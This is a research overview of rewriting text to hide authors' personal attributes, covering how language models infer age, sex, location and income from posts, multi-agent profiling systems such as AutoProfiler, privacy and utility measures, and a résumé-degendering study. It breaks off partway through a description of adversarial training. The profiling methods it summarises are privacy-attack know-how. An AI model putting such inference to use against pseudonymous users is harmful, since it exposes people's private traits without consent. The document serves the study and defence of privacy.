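# Rewriting Text to Hide Personal Attributes: Methods, Measures and the Cost in Usefulness

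## How writing reveals personal attributes, and what a rewrite can hide

Text anonymization means altering a text so that readers learn less about the people behind it. Hospitals, courts and companies have long done this by removing names, addresses and numbers. The remaining words can still reveal information about their author, because people's topics and phrasing vary with their age, sex, schooling, income and home town. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made that information easy to extract, and many researchers have turned from masking single words to rewriting whole passages.

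A fact of this sort about the author is an attribute. Attribute inference is guessing an attribute from the text, whether or not the text states it. The attacker is whoever or whatever makes the guess, which may be a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts), a language model or a human reader. Identifiability is how well the attacker guesses. A good rewrite lowers identifiability and keeps the text's utility, which may refer to its meaning, readability or value for a task such as training a model.

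### Identifiers, attributes and identity

Explicit identifiers, such as a name, street address or account number, single a person out directly. Software can find most of them by their format, and people who post under pseudonyms seldom disclose them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 5% of a sample of active Reddit users had disclosed one.

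A single attribute only narrows down who the author could be, but a few together may identify one person. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) cites a calculation from the 2000 US census in which gender, birth date and postcode were enough to identify 63% of the population.

Writing can also reveal the author's identity directly, rather than through personal attributes, because habits of style recur in everything a person writes. Stylometry, the statistical study of those habits, matches anonymous texts to known authors using features such as the frequency of "is" and "that". Language models can now do this from memory. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous, never-published peer reviews, working from a single review each time. A defence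 against one of these disclosures may do nothing against another. Changing a text's style, for example, doesn't remove the name of the author's town.

Writers reveal most attributes indirectly. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of an online commenter who finds "this left shark thing" hilarious and "walked just by there to see it live after my final exams". "Left shark" is the nickname of a costumed dancer who fell out of step in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, the American football final, in Glendale, Arizona. The commenter therefore very likely lived nearby and was probably a student. Inferring the location takes one piece of general knowledge and one step of reasoning, but software that only looks for place names finds nothing to mask because the comment contains none.

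### What language models can infer

The same group had made the first broad measurement of this ability a year earlier. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading every profile themselves and noting what they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. They could see which forum each comment came from, and used search engines for hard cases. Nine language models then received only the comments, with a fixed prompt and no training for the task. The first guess from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%, from only 40 cases).

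The 85.5% figure is the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with patient human readers. The group took its comments from forums likely to contain personal details, and counted an attribute only if a human reader had inferred it first. The readers labelled 1,184 of the 4,160 possible pairs of profile and attribute, and the test used the 1,066 labels of which they were reasonably sure. The study did not measure how many ordinary users give away a given attribute. The group estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using human readers and took one 240th of the time.

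The group also ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaced every location, date, age, organisation and number it detected with an asterisk. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high given that the tool had removed the locations it detected. The tool helped most where the author had stated the attribute outright. Accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on labels of medium difficulty.

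Attackers have since gained stronger models. Du and colleagues also divided the task among four cooperating copies of a language model: one plans, one fetches a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one resolves contradictions with what the others have found. They compared this system, AutoProfiler, with the single prompt of 2023 on SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic Reddit-style comments whose writers have known attributes.

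| Attribute (accuracy, %) | GPT-4, single prompt | GPT-4, AutoProfiler | GPT-5, single prompt | GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 69.4 | 80.6 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Education | 73.0 | 81.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 66.7 | 75.6 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Location | 80.0 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Occupation | 73.9 | 95.4 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Place of birth | 88.0 | 92.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 79.2 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
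| Sex | 92.8 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

In these figures, dividing the work among several agents matters more than using the newer model. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) did not find that advantage when it ran both methods on GPT-4o and scored them by the same rule. On SynthPAI, the single prompt reached 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. On real Reddit histories, among users whom both methods could process, the single prompt reached 94.8% and AutoProfiler 82.2%. The benefit of using several agents is therefore doubtful and may depend on how near misses are scored, but models can clearly infer personal attributes from text. The newest model in either comparison dates from 2025, so these accuracies are more likely too low than too high for an attacker in late 2026.

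### Why deleting a few telling words does little

A single giveaway like the left shark is easy to delete once somebody has noticed it. Often the evidence lies instead in many small cues scattered over a person's posts, such as a grumble about rent, a university deadline or a turn of phrase. Suppose an attribute has two equally likely values, and a text holds 25 cues, each of which points to the right value 60% of the time, independently of the rest. An attacker who picks the value that most of the cues point to will be right 84.6% of the time. If a rewrite deletes four cues, the attacker is still right 82.6% of the time. Deleting ten of the 25 cues lowers this only to 78.7%.

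Real cues are not independent. Dependence can make the attacker less accurate, but it can also make deleting cues less effective. Suppose the 25 cues come in five groups of five, and cues within a group always agree, as five complaints about the same rent would. The attacker then has only five separate pieces of evidence and is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for 25 independent cues. But deleting one cue from each of four groups changes nothing, because the remaining cues in each group still point the same way. The calculation also gives all cues equal strength. If one of the 25 is as revealing as the left shark reference, removing it alone may provide most of the protection.

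Khan and colleagues tested this deletion on real posts. Their program, GraphProfiler, records which posts support each inference, typically about 3% of a Reddit user's history. They took 30 users whose age or sex the program had inferred correctly, deleted the supporting posts and ran the inference again. It was still correct in 73.3% of cases, because long histories contain substitutes for the deleted cues. On synthetic comments, where histories are short, the figure was 66.4%. Because the experiment included only inferences that were correct at first, almost any change to the histories would have lowered the score. Deleting the same number of random posts from the Reddit histories lowered it to 88.3%, so the 15-point difference between targeted and random deletion is a better estimate of what the targeted posts contributed. For sex, which had two possible values, random guessing would be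 correct about half the time.

### Who rewrites, and against whom

Rewriting happens in two settings. In one, users alter a post before publishing it. They know what they mean to say and can reject a rewrite that gets it wrong, but they see only that post and may have forgotten the hundreds they already have online. Staab and colleagues imagine software that would warn whoever wrote the left-shark comment before they posted it and suggest a less revealing wording.

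In the other setting, a data holder, such as a hospital or a review site, alters a whole corpus before training a model on it or releasing it. If it has records of the writers' attributes, it can check directly how much the text reveals, but it usually cannot ask thousands of writers whether a rewrite still says what they meant. One reason to alter the text, according to Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022) in *You Are What You Write*, is that an insurer could infer demographic facts from people's writing that the law in some places forbids it to ask for. They object to the common practice of replacing identifiers with codes because it assumes that the protected fact is always stated explicitly.

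In both settings, the result depends on what the attacker knows about the rewriting. A static attacker has trained only on unaltered text. An adaptive attacker knows the method, applies it to texts whose authors' attributes it already knows, and trains on the output. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) simulates both in the usual way. It trains the attacker on 90% of a dataset, in its original form for the static attacker and rewritten for the adaptive one, and tests each on a rewritten version of the remaining 10%.

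Small changes to a text can be enough to fool a static attacker, whose classifier has never seen altered text. In an illustration by Wang, a classifier that counts common function words picks the true author of a text out of 17 candidates. After translation software turns the text into German and back into English, which changes only a handful of words, the classifier ranks the author third. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, also tested an adaptive attacker, whose classifier had seen altered text. They took film reviews by ten authors, replaced the words at random with others of related meaning, and had a classifier name the reviewer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. It scored 0.98 on the original reviews. On the altered ones, the static attacker scored 0.28 and the adaptive attacker 0.90, so nearly all of the apparent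 protection disappeared once the classifier had seen altered text.

Mattern and colleagues conclude that anyone designing a serious method has to assume the attacker knows it, because anybody with the rewriting software can produce training examples. A language model given a rewritten text with no hint that it was rewritten is in much the same position as a static attacker, however capable it is, so a test against such a model doesn't show whether the method works against an adaptive attacker.

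### A limit that holds for every attacker

Tests of this kind cover only the attackers the testers thought to try. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much more likely any output can be with one possible input than with another, and this limit holds whatever the attacker knows or learns later.

The textbook example is a survey technique from 1965, which *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020) explains using the question "Have you ever stolen anything?" Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone who has stolen therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 (1/2 from answering truthfully and 1/4 from the second flip), while someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has stolen, so an interviewer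 who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the respondent had stolen can become at most 75% sure. The survey can still estimate how many people have stolen, because the coin's effect on the total is known. If a share θ of the population has stolen, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5θ, so 40% "yes" answers suggest a true share of 30%.

In general, a randomised procedure M is differentially private with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

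Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

In the survey, respondents give the truthful answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4, so *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) puts the privacy budget at ε = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller budget means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the input. At ε = 10, the output an attacker sees can be about 22,000 times as likely under one input as under another, so the guarantee is very weak.

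The strength of the guarantee depends on which inputs count as "neighbouring". In the original, central version, x and x′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, and the noise is added to a statistic computed from the whole database. In the local version, noise is added to each person's data before anyone collects it, as in the survey, and any two inputs count as neighbours. A rewritten post falls under the local version, so, taken strictly, any other post must be able to produce the same output with comparable probability. Mattern and colleagues doubt that text meeting this condition is still useful to an analyst, and they note that practitioners often get around it by choosing a larger budget. The inequality also applies to every part of a text, including the plot of the film under review as well as the reviewer's home town.

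### Why protection costs usefulness

Hiding an attribute can also remove content, because the same words often carry both. Staab and colleagues mention the extreme case of a user who posts an e-mail address so that strangers can write to it. Hiding the address would defeat the purpose of the post. In contrast, an author can usually replace a regional spelling with a neutral one, and no reader will miss the original. The left-shark comment falls between these cases. Rewriting it as "I once saw a funny halftime show live" hides the city and keeps the anecdote but loses the joke.

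Content can also limit how well a rewrite hides an attribute. In a hypothetical forum for midwives where 95% of the members are women, an attacker who always guesses "woman" would be right 95% of the time. This would hold even if a rewrite removed every habit of style and every personal detail, as long as the post was still recognisably about a midwife's own work. Reducing the attacker's accuracy further would require changing the subject of the post. A data holder has the same problem when what a model should learn is correlated with the attribute, because text that is useful for learning one also contains information about the other.

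Some of the loss, however, comes from blunt methods. Plant and colleagues found that differentially private noise could make language models much less useful for judging customer reviews, and that combining it with training against a particular attacker reduced the damage. Masking tools blank out every place and number they detect, whether or not it helps an attacker, and a short comment full of asterisks is hard to read. Replacing "Glendale" with "my town" would hide the name equally well and keep the sentence readable.

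## Measuring identifiability, usefulness and the exchange between them

To compare two rewrites, researchers need to measure both what an attacker can still infer from the text and what the text is still useful for. They use several measures of each, and these often give conflicting results for the same rewrite. Combining them into a single score also requires deciding how much loss of usefulness a gain in privacy justifies.

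### The share of sensitive passages masked

One common measure of privacy compares a program's deletions with those of human readers. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, built a test set for this purpose from 1,268 European Court of Human Rights cases. Annotators marked the personal information in each case and decided what to mask to hide one person's identity. They separated direct identifiers from quasi-identifiers, such as a nationality or a date, which identify somebody only in combination. Of about 155,000 mentions, they classed 4% as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left most of the rest readable.

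A program's recall is the share of the marked information that it masks. Pilán and colleagues count whole entities instead of single mentions. If a name occurs four times and the program masks three of them, a reader still learns the name, so the program gets no credit, whereas counting mentions would give it 75%. Pilán and colleagues also report recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, because a single missed name can undo all the other masking.

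Even under the stricter count, a program can get credit without protecting anything. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment whose author writes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released" and then "Now I am 25". Masking only the first passage leaves the author's age visible. If only the second is masked, an attacker can still work out that the author was born between mid-1997 and mid-1998, because the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and can then calculate the age from the date of the comment. Either way, the program has masked half of the sensitive passages and the attacker still learns the age.

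In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how large this gap can be. For 144 of the court cases, they recorded what a reader could infer about each person under headings such as name, age, nationality and occupation. A masking program trained on the benchmark fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers, but a language model could still infer 67% of the recorded information. Some of that information concerned judges and witnesses, whom the program had not been trained to protect, but the figure for the applicants alone was still 62%. These percentages weight every heading equally, so correctly inferring someone's sex counts as much as correctly inferring their name.

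### Attacker accuracy and the guessing rate

Testers can avoid marking passages by running an attacker on the rewritten text and counting its correct guesses, but they still have to decide what counts as correct. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, accept an age within five years of the true one, require an exact match for education level, and give half a point for a nearly correct occupation.

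Accuracy is also hard to interpret without the guessing rate, which is the accuracy an attacker would get by always naming the most common value without reading the text. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values and a rewrite lowers the attacker's accuracy from 90% to 60%. Accuracy has fallen by a third, but the attacker's advantage over the 50% guessing rate has fallen by three quarters, from 40 percentage points to 10. If 60% of the writers shared one value, the same drop in accuracy would have removed the advantage completely.

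The right guessing rate depends on what the attacker could know anyway. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, which concerns tables of data rather than text, Francis and Wagner (2025) give the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone who knows a person's occupation can do equally well without that person's record, so a guessing rate of 50% would make the attack look far more serious than it is. They therefore compare an attack with the best prediction available from everybody else's data. In a 2014 study of a model for dosing the drug warfarin, an attack appeared to improve on guessing by 22%, but the improvement was only 3% when compared with predictions about patients outside the model's training data.

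For text, the corresponding problem is how to treat the topic. Staab and colleagues describe a rewrite that removed every mention of the author's sex from comments about shades of lipstick. The attacker still guessed correctly that the author was a woman. The researchers leave open whether to call the attribute anonymized, since the attacker relied on a general association and learned nothing specific about this author.

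### What an average can hide

Some attackers return a score instead of a guess, such as the probability that the author is a woman. Testers can then compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman receives a higher score than a randomly chosen man, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not rise just because most of the authors are women.

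The AUROC can still hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attacker recognises 2% of the women with certainty and learns nothing about anyone else. The AUROC is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, almost the same as guessing, even though those women have no protection. Francis and Wagner cite a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings that reached very high confidence for only 2 of its 50 targets. In their own measure, the attacker ranks its guesses by confidence, and they calculate how many are correct among the top few and overall. In more than a quarter of the attacks they tested, this measure and their stricter guessing rate together revealed a risk that the earlier approach had missed.

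Testers can also measure the attacker's confidence. Staab and colleagues had their attacker label each guess as based on direct evidence in the text or only on a statistical association. After rewriting, the attacker made fewer correct guesses, and more of those were based on association alone. These labels depend on the attacker's account of its own reasoning, which may be wrong. An attacker can also be confident but mistaken, so testers need another measure, such as the entropy of its guesses, to tell whether a rewrite has left it unsure or misled it.

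### The privacy budget as a measure

The privacy budget ε is hard to interpret. Ren, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *How do we measure privacy in text?*, surveyed 47 papers and point out that a reader cannot tell from a value such as 4 or 8 how much information will leak. They note that recent studies therefore report attack results alongside ε.

A smaller privacy budget (ε) may not mean stronger protection when the methods differ. Mattern and colleagues compared two methods of random word replacement on film reviews. One with ε = 6 reduced the adaptive attacker's score from 0.98 to 0.58, while the other, with ε = 0.5, reduced it only to 0.97. The methods measure the distance between words differently, so their budgets have different units. The second also didn't change words outside its vocabulary of about 10,000, which strictly speaking breaks the privacy guarantee. Text length also matters,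 because a budget of 10 per word can add up to 1,000 over a 100-word post.

### Measuring usefulness

The simplest measures of utility count the words that two texts share. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the rewrite's words and short phrases also occur in the original. ROUGE, developed for summarization, usually measures how much of the original recurs in the rewrite. Neither measures meaning directly. If the original is "The food was good", then "The food was not good" contains all of its words despite reversing its meaning, while "We enjoyed our meal" has a similar meaning but contains none of them. Ren and colleagues found that some researchers treat a high BLEU score as a sign of leakage, so papers can disagree about whether the same score is good or bad.

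Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tester calculates how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Texts with similar meanings score close to 1. The score may be high even when the rewrite is barely readable, so some researchers also measure perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing.

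Others test the rewritten text on a downstream task, such as training a classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Mattern and colleagues used all three measures on their film reviews, and their results for two kinds of rewriting show how far the measures can diverge:

| Film reviews | Attacker's score | Sentiment score | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
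| Original | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 44.5 |
| Words replaced at random | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1,414 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 33.9 |

The randomly altered reviews are closer to the originals and better for training a sentiment classifier, but their perplexity is about 30 times that of the originals. The paraphrases are fluent and hide the reviewer better, but they preserve less of the opinion. Perplexity matters to somebody posting a review, but not to a data holder who only wants a sentiment classifier. The sentiment score doesn't measure whether the reviews would still be useful for other purposes, such as studying which actors people mention.

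For masking, Pilán and colleagues measure utility by how much information a program removes unnecessarily. They use a language model to estimate the probability of each masked word, given the rest of the document, and assign the word an information content of −log(probability). A word with a predicted probability of 90% has an information content of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms), while one with a probability of 0.1% has about 6.9. Masking the second word unnecessarily therefore counts as a much greater loss of utility, because readers cannot fill it in from the context.

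Many recent studies use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads both versions and scores the rewrite. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 rate readability and preservation of meaning from 1 to 10, and averaged these ratings with ROUGE. Kim and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a third rating, for whether the rewrite introduces new information. The choice of judge affects the results. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) had three models each score one rewriting method on both privacy and utility, and the method's best combined score ranged from 0.291 to 0.368.

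Staab and colleagues checked their judge against 50 human participants, who gave five ratings to each of 200 altered texts, and found strong overall agreement. The participants also said whether they would use the altered text in an online conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts rewritten once by a language model scored 0.79 for meaning and 1.00 for usability, while texts rewritten three times scored 0.67 and 0.88. People evidently accept some loss of meaning, though authors might mind more than these participants, who were judging comments they had not written.

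### Relative gain

Mattern and colleagues proposed relative gain to combine the two sides in one number:

relative gain = U_p/U_o − P_p/P_o

Here U is the utility score and P is the attacker's score. The subscripts o and p mark the original and privatised texts. An unchanged text scores 1 − 1 = 0. A positive result means that the attacker's score has fallen by a larger proportion than the utility score.

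The relative gain depends heavily on the attacker. For the randomly altered reviews in the table above, it is 0.52/0.71 − 0.90/0.98 = −0.19 with an adaptive attacker. With a static attacker and a sentiment classifier, both trained only on the original reviews, the same rewrites have a relative gain of 0.43/0.71 − 0.28/0.98 = +0.32.

It also depends on where guessing falls on the scale. Mattern and colleagues used a scale on which guessing scores 0, but later papers often apply the formula to accuracy or the related measure F1, where guessing can score much higher. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024), in *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, randomly altered customer reviews and tried to predict the reviewer's sex. The attacker's F1 was 68.7 on the original reviews and settled at about 57.9 on the most heavily altered ones, while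 the sentiment score fell from 98.5 to 48.1. Both low figures recur with no variation between training runs, as they would if the classifiers always gave the same answer, so they are almost certainly the guessing rates.

At one intermediate setting, the sentiment score was 83.4 and the attacker's score 61.3. The formula gives a relative gain of −0.05, which suggests that the rewrite reduced utility proportionally more than it reduced the attacker's success. Subtracting the guessing rates from all the scores reverses that conclusion. The text then keeps 70% of its utility (35.3 of 50.4 points) and the attacker keeps 31% of its advantage (3.4 of 10.8 points), for a relative gain of +0.39. This corrected figure is imprecise because the attacker's original advantage was so small. Meisenbacher and colleagues observed a variation of two points between training runs, which is almost a fifth of that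 advantage.

Kim and colleagues report an "overall score", which they define as the relative improvement in privacy minus the relative loss of utility. This is relative gain under another name:

(P_o − P_p)/P_o − (U_o − U_p)/U_o = U_p/U_o − P_p/P_o

Their best result, for example, lowered the attacker's accuracy from 0.625 to 0.263 and kept utility at 0.862, compared with 1 for the original text. Its score is 0.862 − 0.263/0.625 = 0.441.

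Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh use the same score, and two of their results show how much a reader can miss by looking only at that score. Both results come from small language models trained to rewrite comments. The attacker's accuracy on the original comments was 0.620.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy | 0.262 | 0.195 |
| Utility (average of the next three rows) | 0.791 | 0.683 |
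| Meaning preserved | 0.598 | 0.421 |
| Readability | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Freedom from invented content | 0.783 | 0.646 |
| Overall score | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The scores are 0.791 − 0.262/0.620 and 0.683 − 0.195/0.620, which both round to 0.368, but Result B preserves much less of the meaning and adds more invented content. Utility falls less sharply than meaning because readability, which makes up a third of the average, hardly changes.

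Some of Result B's advantage in privacy may not be real. The attacker's accuracy on gender, which has two values in this dataset, was 0.250, while random guessing would give about 0.5. Either the attacker often failed to give a usable answer or the rewrites misled it. If they misled it, an attacker who discovered this could reverse its guesses and be right up to 75% of the time. The overall score still counts any drop below the guessing rate as additional privacy.

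In relative gain, a 10% loss of a text's utility cancels out a 10% drop in the attacker's success. Changing the weights can change which result ranks first. If utility counts three times as much as privacy in a weighted average, Result A scores 0.74 and Result B scores 0.68. With the weights reversed, Result B scores 0.68 and Result A scores 0.63. *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) uses an explicit weight in its composite score, and one of the methods it compares drops well below first place when privacy counts for more.

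### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve shows how much utility a method keeps at each level of identifiability, so nobody has to fix the relative weight of the two in advance. Readers can decide how much risk they accept and see which method keeps the most utility at that level. When a method rewrites a text repeatedly, each round gives one point on the curve.

Result A is one point on the curve for Kim and colleagues' method, and Result B is one point on the curve for Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's method. In another round, the second method reduced the attacker's accuracy to 0.260 with a utility of 0.815, slightly better than Result A on both measures. The first method never brought the attacker's accuracy below 0.244, where its utility was 0.698. The second method reached 0.195 with slightly less utility. On these figures the second method offers the better choices, although comparing Results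 A and B by their overall score would suggest a tie. Each curve holds only for one attacker and one measure of utility, and a stronger attacker could change which method does better.

### What the law asks

Ren and colleagues sort the privacy measures in their 47 papers into six groups, according to what each measure tests:

| Notion of privacy | Question |
|---|---|
| Identifier removal | Do names, addresses and other identifiers remain? |
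| Attribute inference | Can an attacker guess a trait such as sex or age? |
| Reconstruction | Can an attacker recover the original text or pick it out from a collection? |
| Semantic inference | Does the altered text still imply something sensitive? |
| Dataset membership | Can an attacker tell whether a given record was in the source data? |
| Theoretical bounds | How much could any attacker learn at most? |

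Only nine of the papers measured attribute inference. A text can pass one privacy test and fail another. In one of the survey's examples, a rewrite replaces a diagnosis of lung cancer with the statement that the patient began aggressive chemotherapy, which still tells any reader that the patient has cancer.

The survey also compares these measures with the two ways of de-identifying health records allowed by the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 listed types of identifier. Recall tests this fairly directly, although few test sets follow the legal list. Under Expert Determination, a statistical expert attests that the risk of re-identification is "very small". Simulated attacks are the relevant test of that risk.

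The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. As Ren and colleagues read it, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means "reasonably likely to be used", including combining the text with outside information. They consider reconstruction attacks among the measures closest to this standard, but most studies run a single fixed attacker and rarely vary the background information it starts with. High recall, though useful evidence under Safe Harbor, is therefore weak evidence under the GDPR.

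Both standards are mainly about identity, as Pilán and colleagues point out, and attributes matter chiefly because they help establish it. A post that reveals only its author's age and sex could therefore count as anonymous. Hiding both might not be enough if the writing style identifies the author. However, Francis and Wagner note that inference is one of three criteria for judging anonymity in a 2014 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. The opinion does not specify how much inference is acceptable.

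## Removing gender from résumés used to train a hiring model

Companies that use software to screen job applications often train it on their own past decisions. If their recruiters favoured men, the software can learn to do the same, even without a record of each applicant's gender, if the résumés contain signs of it. A screening tool at Amazon learned from past hiring to rate men's résumés higher than women's. One possible remedy is to remove the signs of gender from the résumés before training. An employer is well placed to test this because its records show both the applicants' gender and who received a callback.

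Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used such records from eight US IT firms, covering 709,000 résumés. Men and women tend to have different occupations, so a classifier could guess gender fairly well from skills and job titles alone. To prevent this, Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man they could match with a woman who had the same degree and field of study, similar skills and job titles, and experience within two years of his. They matched 174,000 men, which left 348,000 résumés.

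### Deleting names, gendered words and hobbies

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted more and more text and measured how well a classifier could still separate men's résumés from women's. Their measure was AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Their first classifier was based only on which words a résumé contained, and gave more weight to rare ones. It scored 0.85 on the matched résumés. Deleting names, e-mail addresses and links lowered this to 0.78, and deleting 29 gendered words, such as "she", "waitress" and "fraternity", lowered it to 0.75. Deleting every hobby on a Wikipedia list made no further difference.

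They then trained a stronger classifier, BigBird, on the same cleaned text. BigBird is a 2020 language model designed for long documents, and it also takes context and word order into account. It scored 0.82, so the cleaned résumés contained considerably more information about gender than the simpler classifier had detected. Parasurama and Sedoc do not report BigBird's score on the original résumés, so it is unclear how much the deletions lowered it.

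The words that BigBird still relied on most included obvious ones that were missing from the list of gendered words, such as "his", "actress" and "mom". They also included "grace" and "hopper", which probably refer to the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing, and "wellesley", which probably refers to a women's college. A longer list could cover all of these. But BigBird also associated "volunteered" and "diligently" with women and "founded" and "aggressively" with men, and deleting words like these removes part of what applicants say about their work.

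Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted such words from the test résumés anyway. They picked the most predictive ones using SHAP values, which estimate how much each word contributes to a model's prediction.

| Predictive words deleted | AUROC, all applicants | AUROC, applicants for the same job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
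| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The slow decline suggests that the evidence of gender is spread thinly over a very large vocabulary. Deleting the 1,000 words most predictive of gender lowered the classifier's score by only 0.04.

### What the deletions cost

To measure utility, Parasurama and Sedoc trained another BigBird model to predict callbacks from a résumé and a short job description, then tested it on the same altered résumés. They report that the AUROC for gender could fall to about 0.7, at a little over 10,000 deleted words, before the callback predictions got worse. At that point, the gender classifier still had more than 60% of its original advantage over guessing (0.20 of 0.32). Deleting 40,000 words almost hid gender but made the callback predictions useless.

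Callbacks are an awkward measure of usefulness here because they are the decisions suspected of bias. If recruiters favoured men, a model that can no longer detect gender will predict their decisions less accurately, and this will appear in the results as a loss of usefulness.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, could separate the two effects because they used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a fair score and a score biased by gender. They trained models on the biased scores, using either the original biographies or versions without names, pronouns and titles. With BERT, a widely used language model, removing these words increased the average error against the biased scores from 0.039 to 0.050, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model became better at finding the 100 candidates with the highest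 fair scores. Its own top 100 included 67% of the women in that group, up from 39%, and 82% of the men, down from 92%. The average of these two percentages rose for all nine language models they tried. Real employers don't have fair scores, so they could easily mistake this improvement for a loss of accuracy.

The cleaned biographies still revealed gender. New classifiers trained on them and the structured part of each CV predicted gender correctly 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with at least 96.9% on the originals and 50% for guessing.

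### Why debiased word embeddings barely helped

An employer could change the numbers that represent words inside a model instead of deleting the words. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. These lists also reflect stereotypes, so "computer programmer" is close to "man" and "homemaker" is close to "woman". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a correction that finds the direction separating words such as "he" and "she", then removes the component along that direction from words that ought to be neutral.

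Parasurama and Sedoc averaged the numbers representing each résumé's words and trained a classifier to predict gender from these averages. It scored 0.68 with the ordinary numbers and 0.67 with the corrected ones. The correction weakens a general association between certain words and gender, but men and women still put different words in their résumés. The corrected numbers still distinguish "volunteered" from "founded", so a classifier trained on labelled résumés can learn which of the two is more common among women. Parasurama and Sedoc therefore expected such corrections to help against stereotypes in language but not against the bias of past recruiters, which a model can reproduce using any sign of gender in the text.

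### What a retrained attacker might recover

The scores for résumés with thousands of words deleted, including the AUROC of 0.54 after 40,000 deletions, probably understate how well gender can still be predicted, though the experiment cannot show by how much. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the words that their BigBird classifier relied on and did not retrain it as they did so, which made it a static attacker. Suppose that women use both "volunteered" and "organized" more often than men, and that the classifier depends mainly on the first. Deleting "volunteered" would then lower its score sharply, but an adaptive attacker, trained on résumés without that word, would learn to use "organized".

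The measured loss in usefulness may be wrong too. Parasurama and Sedoc appear to have used the same screening model throughout, but an employer would train its model on the cleaned résumés, and that model could learn to make better use of the remaining words. The published figures may therefore overstate both how well the deletions hid gender and how much they reduced the résumés' usefulness.

An earlier experiment shows how far an attacker's failure can mislead. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied adversarial training, which leaves the text alone and tries to remove an attribute from a model's internal representation of it. One part of the model, the encoder, turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A second part uses those numbers for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet is positive. A third part, the adversary,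 uses them to predict the attribute. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

L(main task) − L(adversary),

where L is the prediction error, so the encoder improves when the main task goes well and the adversary does badly.

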